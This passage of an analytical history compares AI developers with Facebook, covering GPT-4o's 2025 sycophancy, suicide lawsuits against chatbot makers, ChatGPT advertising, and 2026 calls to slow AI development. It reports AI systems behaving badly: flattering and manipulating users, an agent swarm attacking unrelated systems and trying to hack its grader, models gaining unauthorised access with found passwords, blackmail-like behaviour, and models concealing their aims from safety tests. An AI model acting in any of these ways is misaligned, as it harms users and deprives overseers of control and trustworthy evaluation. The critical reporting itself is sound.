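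The companies and their leaders have also begun to spend on elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against state AI laws. Meta set up its own group in California the same month. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Amodei has since called for more than any of these laws require. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published after Mythos Preview, he argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were right when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that this time had passed. He wrote that governments should now require outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. He also argued that governments should be able to block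 or reverse the release of a model that fails, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a matching legislative proposal and promised substantial money to support it.

The proposal partly answers Williams and Freund, who had complained in the spring that Anthropic wasn't lobbying as hard as its own reasoning required. Like most safety regulation, it would be easier for a well-funded company with a large testing staff to bear than for a small rival. But it would also let a government stop Anthropic's next model, which is more than the company is now willing to promise to do itself.

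## 2023 to 2026: chatbot harms that resemble those of social media

Families and states have taken AI developers to court over flattery, emotional dependence and chatbots' replies to suicidal teenagers. These harms look more like Meta's problems than anything in the extinction statement, and none of them is among the four dangers that Dario Amodei wants governments to test for.

### What the founders foresaw

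OpenAI's founders did not mention children, mental health or emotional dependence in their 2015 announcement or the 2018 Charter. Anthropic came slightly closer in its 2023 essay on AI safety, where it listed sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) among the flaws its staff had already seen. But the essay was mainly about much more powerful systems.

The companies' researchers saw more of these risks. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks of language models, including the risk that people would treat a humanlike chatbot as a person and trust it too much. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, who later resigned from Anthropic, led a study that traced part of the problem to training, because the people whose ratings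 shape these models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

OpenAI warned about dependence in August 2024, three months after releasing GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It wrote in its safety report that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for other people. So AI researchers had described both flattery and dependence in print before either became a scandal, which Facebook's staff had not done for the effects of News Feed in 2006.

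Regulators also raised concerns about children early. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion app, because of the risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. At the end of March it blocked ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI restored the service in April after asking Italian users to confirm their age. It did not introduce a serious age check in other countries for almost three years.

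Elon Musk, the founder with the longest record of public warnings about AI, released one of the least cautious products. In July 2025 his company xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious animated companion with an affection score that rose as users chatted. A high score unlocked more sexual behaviour. Musk's fear of extinction from AI evidently did not make him worry about this design.

### The flattery update of April 2025

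About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality on 24 April 2025. The new version praised bad ideas and, more seriously, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a much better one a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

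OpenAI shapes a model's manner largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

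A small change in the weight of each signal can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that looked useful separately had combined in a similar way to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

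OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy for understandable reasons. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because people enjoy flattery and OpenAI was judging the model by much the same measure that had distorted it. A few expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

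OpenAI also disclosed that the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The GPT-4o users whom flattery could hurt were not trying to misuse the model. The social media companies had made a similar mistake when they wrote long rulebooks about bad posts and hardly examined the feed. The Model Spec had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but nobody had turned it into a test.

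OpenAI responded quickly. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update reached all users, it could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality issues as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics looked good.

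### Thumbs and feeds

Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the GPT-4o update went wrong in similar ways. Both companies wanted something hard to measure, meaningful contact in one case and helpfulness in the other, and used people's immediate reactions as a substitute. As a result, both systems favoured things that neither company had set out to promote. It is a little discouraging that thumbs-up ratings failed too, because they are arguably a better measure than comments. A user who gives a thumbs-up is at least stating an opinion, while someone who writes an angry comment may hate the post.

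But social media's ranking software chooses among posts that people have written, while a chatbot writes its own text and can fit it to one user's worries. A nasty post can affect thousands of readers as well as the person it attacks. Chatbot conversations are private, so critics learned about GPT-4o's flattery from users who posted theirs online, and users who believed the flattery had less reason to share them.

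A ranking system also tends to learn each person's habits separately, whereas OpenAI had changed one model that everyone shared. That made the error immediate and widespread, but easier to undo. Facebook took more than two years to remove the weight it gave to angry reactions, partly because managers were judged on a measure that would fall as a result. OpenAI had less to lose in April 2025. ChatGPT carried no advertising, most of its users paid nothing, and every extra conversation used computing power that the company had to pay for. It still wanted growth to impress investors, but more time in the app didn't automatically mean more money.

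### The lawsuits over suicides

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. It was the first American lawsuit to blame a chatbot for a death. Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had close business ties to the company.

Character.AI argued that the American constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech, that product liability law doesn't apply to a service, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty the company owed, as quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design,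 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She also kept Google and the two founders in the case, a decision that the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the families, considered especially notable. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, so no jury will test her reasoning in those cases.

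Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that it was the first such suit against the company. The Raines say in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about suicide. They allege that it validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods. They blame design choices such as a memory for personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy and a tendency to prolong conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that their lawyers also say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but never ended them.

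OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, from Bloomberg Law, quotes the company as calling the death devastating but "not caused by ChatGPT". Both sides' facts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do harm by carrying on the conversation afterwards. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a dependent user is most likely to have.

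Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattery update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI fixed the update by restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model the Raines blame. The quick rollback removed an unusually sycophantic version but didn't settle whether the ordinary one was safe.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve cases and paused them until a judge was assigned to manage them (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it.

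By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court must still decide whether ChatGPT is a product, to which strict liability for defects can apply, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If his family's account is right, neither step was enough to prevent his death. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, and parents who aren't worried are unlikely to look for controls.

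State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, seven weeks after the Meta settlement. They allege that the company made false claims about safety, collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery to make users dependent. As evidence that OpenAI's commitment to safety was a façade, they cite its nonprofit origins and its unkept 2023 promise of computing power for safety research (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

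### How many people, and how much harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 1.2 million people. The same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

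These figures don't mean that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, so any service this large will have many suicidal users, and some of them may get help they wouldn't have looked for elsewhere. But even rare failures matter at this scale. If 1% of those 1.2 million people got a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the estimate, especially since Meta had kept much of its research on teenagers private until Frances Haugen leaked it.

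Experiments on ordinary users have had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. But they measured the effect over minutes and days, while the concern is mostly about effects over months.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with OpenAI, ran a longer trial, published in March 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked, making nine groups. Differences between the groups were small. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.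 The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to talk, so the loneliness may have come first. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning 3,532 participants to different versions of a model. They had adjusted the model's internal workings to make each version more or less relationship-seeking. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them. Extensive use brought no discernible improvement in their psychological or social health. This combination is worrying and resembles the case of the students who used TikTok heavily but would have paid for everyone to lose it.

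Two other studies help explain why companies might build such products anyway. De Freitas and two co-authors examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that the apps answered roughly 40% of them with guilt, neediness or other emotional pressure. In tests on 3,300 adults, the strongest of these tactics increased participants' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Much of that activity came from curiosity or anger, so a company that judged the tactics by engagement would have counted activity driven by anger as success.

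Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving or hurting someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. A company that follows its customers' preferences will therefore tend to make its models more flattering, even if nobody there wants that.

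None of these trials included children or lasted much longer than a month, so they can't show how years of chatbot use affect a 13-year-old. Customers' reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 is stronger evidence of attachment. Some said they had lost a friend. Unlike the Facebook users who demanded in 2006 that the company remove a new feature, these customers wanted a product back. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, shortly before other customers began to blame it for deaths. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

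### Advertising in ChatGPT

In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI, unlike social media companies, did not depend on advertising and was not trying to get people to use its products more and more. A year later he told an audience at Harvard that combining advertisements with AI was "uniquely unsettling" to him and called advertising "a last resort".

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States, and the first ones appeared on 9 February. They went to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. The company set several limits:

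- advertisements appear separately from answers, carry a label and do not influence what ChatGPT writes
- advertisers do not see users' conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data
- users can turn off personalisation
- no advertisements for users who say they are under 18, or whom OpenAI's software predicts to be, and none near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics

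It also said it does not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. These are better rules than Facebook had when it began selling advertisements, and the company gives up some revenue by banning advertisements near conversations about mental health.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned when the test began and compared the company with Facebook in a New York Times essay. She expected the first advertisements to follow the rules but worried that OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override them. She recalled that Facebook had once promised its users a vote on its policies. The comparison is fair because outsiders can check whether an advertisement is labelled but not what OpenAI rewards its models for in training. Once longer conversations offer more places for advertisements, OpenAI also has more financial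 reason to increase engagement than it did in April 2025.

Luca Belli, who used to work at Twitter, is more concerned about privacy. Belli writes that a social media company has to infer that someone likes dogs from the pictures they look at, whereas people tell a chatbot their preferences and even their medical secrets directly. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. It could afford to because it earns most of its money from businesses. It is unclear whether it would make the same choice if it had several hundred million non-paying users.

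### How quickly the companies acted

OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to point people in distress towards help. The measures aimed at children came much later. The last column shows the time since the first lawsuit over a death against each company.

| Measure | Date | Time since launch | Time since first death lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
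| Character.AI: separate model for under-18s | December 2024 | 2 years 3 months | 2 months |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | 3 years 2 months | 13 months |
| ChatGPT: parental controls | September 2025 | 2 years 10 months | 1 month |
| ChatGPT: software that estimates users' ages | January 2026 | 3 years 2 months | 5 months |
| ChatGPT: teen accounts | August 2026 | 3 years 9 months | 12 months |

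Instagram, by comparison, opened in 2010 and introduced parental supervision in 2022. Measured from launch, the AI companies acted several times faster, which supports the Associated Press' view that they are acting sooner than social media platforms did. But ChatGPT also grew several times faster, and hundreds of millions of people were using it before it had parental controls. Nearly every date in the table falls after a lawsuit, and most fall soon after. The companies had known about the risk to minors since at least the Italian decisions of early 2023, so lawsuits, rather than warnings, seem to have determined when they acted.

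Lawmakers also acted sooner on chatbots than they had on social media. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. The state had no comparable rule for social media in 2007.

The measures vary in strength. OpenAI's parental controls let a parent set quiet hours, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, but only after parent and child have linked their accounts. The 2026 teen accounts go further by banning romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Anthropic has always required Claude's users to be 18 or over, which is stricter than OpenAI's rule but weak if nobody checks users' ages.

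Tom Siegel, the founder of Google's trust and safety team, thinks children could still fare worse with AI than they did with social media. In Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children* (2026), he calls on Anthropic and OpenAI to check ages more thoroughly and on Google to let people switch off AI answers in search, as they can already filter out explicit material. He accepts that this might reduce usage or profits for a while. Google responded that parents can turn off a child's access to search altogether, which is not the option Siegel asked for. OpenAI said it uses people's behaviour as well as their stated age to identify children, and that no method is perfect.

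Jonathan Haidt agrees with Siegel and is especially worried about children becoming attached to chatbots and letting them do their thinking. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, points out that the Meta settlement limits teenagers' hours, but a similar limit on chatbots would also cut off tutoring and legitimate homework help. Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers had used chatbots, mostly to look things up or do schoolwork, and that about 12% had turned to them for emotional support or advice. A general time limit would therefore work poorly, since it would restrict the majority to reach the 12%, some of whom may need only a few minutes to get dangerous advice.

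## September to December 2026: calls for a slowdown and a share prospectus

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down. Google then released four models in seven weeks, and Anthropic held the largest share sale in history. For that sale, Anthropic had to tell investors in writing what its technology might do to the world, as Facebook had to in 2012.

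The public argument began in early September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of possible doom. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), Berkowitz says this "very public resignation" brought the safety debate to public attention and describes a surge of outrage in Congress. Jan Leike's 2024 departure from OpenAI had caused much less alarm outside the industry. Dario Amodei published an essay within days of the researcher's resignation, though Berkowitz cautions that it wasn't necessarily a reply.

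### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought that, if left unchecked, this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

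His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

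The incident is better evidence than anything the founders had in 2015, when Sam Altman could only argue that a machine might ignore human interests in pursuit of some other goal. The forecast of six to twelve months has much weaker support, because it depends on how fast capabilities grow, which one incident can't show. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

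He proposed three measures:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside testers, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
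- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators straight away, whatever its rivals did. The other two measures needed the consent of others. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

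The one immediate commitment therefore provides information but doesn't slow anything. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have the state's authority, while evaluators work at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to stop training a model. Companies can easily end that kind of arrangement, as Facebook did when it suspended researchers' accounts and closed the tool that others relied on. Still, evaluators who watch a model being trained should learn much more than outsiders who test it shortly before release, and throwing them out would embarrass the company.

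Amodei also explained why he was asking for a slowdown after declining to sign the call for a pause in 2023. He argued that a pause then would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, provide many examples of what goes wrong, and another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

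This argument has some merit, though Amodei's record counts against it a little. In 2016 he and his co-authors argued that researchers could make progress on accidents with the systems they already had, and Anthropic's staff were publishing useful work on flattery in 2022. The timing is also awkward, because companies would slow down only once their models were dangerous enough for researchers to learn from, which is when the companies would have the most money at stake.

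He specified that pacing meant developers would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. He added that a coordinated approach would let companies do this without giving up commercial advantage. That makes the proposal easier to accept, and a company that agrees with it gives up very little until the coordination exists.

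### Agreement and objections

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", Berkowitz reports, and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also supported the call. All four developers whose founders had warned early of catastrophe now officially supported a slowdown.

Altman's promise of access was the most substantial of these replies. Musk offered no comparable measure, and he had a business reason to be pleasant about Anthropic's chief executive, since the company is a major customer of his data centres. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to pass a national law requiring tests of frontier models, take the power to block any that prove unsafe, and ban the sale of the most advanced chips to countries such as China.

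The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Strict testing rules would favour a company of Anthropic's size, but that doesn't make the danger imaginary. A company that wanted only to hamper its rivals would be unlikely to start by giving outsiders access to its own offices.

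David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, answered the developers' wish to slow down with "go ahead". The reply is glib, but the developers' position does have a weakness, because no law stops a developer from slowing down by itself, and the companies asking for a collective slowdown were also setting the pace. Amodei would answer that a developer that slows down alone gives up its lead to less careful ones. Anthropic had already used that argument in February to justify dropping its general commitment to pause.

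Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objected that Amodei was offering self-regulation and that Anthropic hadn't delayed its share sale. Anthropic filed its prospectus six weeks after the essay. A public company can slow down, but its managers then have to explain each slower quarter to shareholders who expected growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the sale. The company could have waited a few months without risking its survival, and the expense would have made the delay persuasive.

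The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which AI escapes human control, wanted the companies to go further than Amodei proposed. His own dates support that view. If a swarm might be able to take over the internet by some point between March and September 2027, a plan whose only immediate measure is better observation looks inadequate. Amodei could reply that observation has to come first because nobody can coordinate a slowdown without a way to verify it. That is a good reason to start with evaluators, but a poor reason to delay other precautions.

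### The White House Accord

On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. After a White House meeting on AI that day, Amodei took questions alongside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, who had for years called fears of AI overblown.

The Accord is voluntary. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Its first firm deadlines came two months later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

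These dates mean that companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors should apply. The White House commitments of 2023 also give reason for caution, since companies could show that they had kept only a little over half of them on average. But Meta and xAI have now accepted the same deadline as Anthropic, although in 2025 Meta refused to sign any part of the European Union's code of practice and xAI signed only one chapter. Meta apparently responded more to a president's invitation than its founder had to two decades of warnings from other people.

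### New models and frightened staff

The agreement in September had no obvious effect on the release of new models. In August OpenAI had said it would slow development of its Astra model because of concerns about cybersecurity. The delay can't have been long, because by late October Mowshowitz was listing Astra among the reasons Anthropic had struggled against its rivals. By mid-November an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two strongest models on the market, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

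Google released models even more often. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The number of releases is a poor measure of pace in Amodei's sense, since a company can release several variations on one advance. But one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher than its predecessor on the firm's index. Google at first opened that model only to selected users, which is a precaution of a kind.

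On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies permanently.

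"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. But the companies' replies confirmed part of what was reported. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. Its point is correct and a little alarming, because a developer uses its best internal models to write code and do research, including safety research, and so can depend on a dangerous model that it keeps from the public.

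The founders had warned about systems that didn't exist yet, while these employees had apparently watched particular models resist control. At Facebook, the comparable employees were the researchers whose findings Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, years after they began writing them up. The AI companies' staff got their fears into the press much faster, perhaps because their employers had been telling them for years that such fears were reasonable.

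### Amodei's second essay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He outlined a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and set a pace for the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

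Amodei also gave his fullest explanation of how a careful company is supposed to improve careless ones. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them attracted by some responsible practice. He asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

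Amodei is our only source for how often the recruiting trick works, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the evidence that safety-minded founders mattered mostly through the people they attracted. It works for practices that a rival can easily copy. An engineer may well choose Anthropic because of its safety research, and OpenAI can then hire more safety researchers. A company seems less likely to leave a profitable model unreleased for six months to attract recruits. On pauses, developers seem to have influenced each other in the opposite direction, each citing the possibility of careless rivals as a reason to loosen its own rules.

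Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believed AI could be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a stronger promise than anything in the safety policy Anthropic adopted that July, because it has no exception for careless rivals. But it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody else can tell when the condition has been met. Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many Anthropic employees doubted the strongest models could be released safely. Their doubts don't contradict Amodei's statement, since they might still believe that AI can be made safe eventually, but whether the promise requires Anthropic to stop may depend on whose belief counts.

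The table sets out where the various proposals stood in early December.

| Measure | Who has agreed | Force at present | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | A public promise, which Anthropic has begun to carry out | A law to cover other developers |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies | A voluntary commitment, due by 31 December | Minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
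| Shared limits on the speed of progress | Several chief executives, in principle | None | Rivals and governments |
| Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic, which follows parts of it voluntarily | None | Congress |
| Coordination with China | The US government has taken steps towards an incident hotline | None on developers | Both governments |

Amodei's promise in an essay is not enough for a court to make Anthropic keep the evaluators. The promise would have some legal force if the company wrote it into the safety framework that California now requires it to publish and follow, at least until the company changed the text. A new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if it took up Amodei's outline immediately, it would be legislating during the six to twelve months in which he feared a serious attack.

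### The missions in the two prospectuses

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. Facebook filed its prospectus on 1 February 2012. The two documents are worth comparing because the same law governs both and each company was describing itself while seeking investors' money.

Facebook's prospectus includes a personal letter from Zuckerberg, which Bulawayo24 reprinted in *Letter from Facebook founder, Mark Zuckerberg* (2012). He repeated the mission of openness and connection and predicted that a more connected world would bring a stronger economy "with more authentic businesses". He also cited the motto of the company's engineering culture, "Move fast and break things", and explained that people who never break anything probably aren't moving fast enough. The motto, which he applied to software, shows that he expected mistakes to have minor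 consequences.

Anthropic's main promise to the public is its charter's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its claims about benefits are at least as ambitious as Zuckerberg's. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that intelligence is now "something humans can build", and that AI will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. But the company expects good outcomes, such as cures for major diseases, "if managed well", a condition Zuckerberg did not attach to his case for connection.

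Facebook also presented several features that later caused trouble as selling points. It described itself as a "powerful social distribution tool" that gave people whatever it believed they would find most compelling. It cited 2.7 billion likes and comments a day as a sign of its success. And it told investors that users "can control what they share and with whom they share it", two months after the Federal Trade Commission had announced charges that they often couldn't. Facebook must have known about those charges, though it hadn't admitted them.

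### Harms to the public

Facebook's warnings about its users' welfare dealt mainly with privacy and data security. It warned that outside developers who stored users' information might break its rules or fail to protect the data, which is roughly what happened with Cambridge Analytica. The company presented this risk as a threat to its reputation. It did not warn investors that its ranking software might spread hatred or make teenagers unhappy, and in 2012 there was little research showing either risk.

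Anthropic names far more harms, and far larger ones. It warns of existential risks, attempts by AI to manipulate people, and models that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Nolan reports that it also mentions surveillance by authoritarian governments and a concentration of wealth and power that could destabilise countries. A catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

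Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also disclosed that its models had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and were getting better at concealing their aims from safety tests, which might make its measurements of their behaviour less reliable.

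In a passage of the prospectus about competition, Anthropic told investors that its success depended largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities might therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Amodei had given almost exactly this as his reason for slowing down, but the prospectus presented it as a consequence of the business plan.

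Mowshowitz finds a sharper conflict. In his reading, that plan centers on "closing the loop", which means having AI build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A month later Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every developer, since Anthropic then wouldn't fall behind its rivals by accepting them. No such limits exist yet, and Anthropic has told its new shareholders that it intends to pursue the process Amodei thinks the law should restrain.

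In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic counts each of these harms only as a possible cost to the company. He has helped compile a register of 103 AI risks from court cases, investigations and technical reports. Some of them affect people with no connection to any shareholder, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic material was traumatic. By Chakravorti's count, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

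He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. His complaint describes the prospectus fairly, but it is mostly a complaint about what prospectuses are for. The point about insurance supports his case better than his own argument does. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so if a disaster costs more than Anthropic and its insurers can pay, the public bears the rest. A document limited to shareholders' losses will therefore leave out most of the damage in the cases that worried the founders.

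### Why companies list so many risks

Axios counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus and 15,600 in Facebook's. Most of that difference may reflect how lawyers write these documents now, rather than greater candor from Anthropic's founders. Axios also counted 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company founded in 2021 whose machines nobody expects to threaten humanity. Anthropic's risk factors also covered ordinary business problems at length, including its lease payments and its dispute with the Pentagon.

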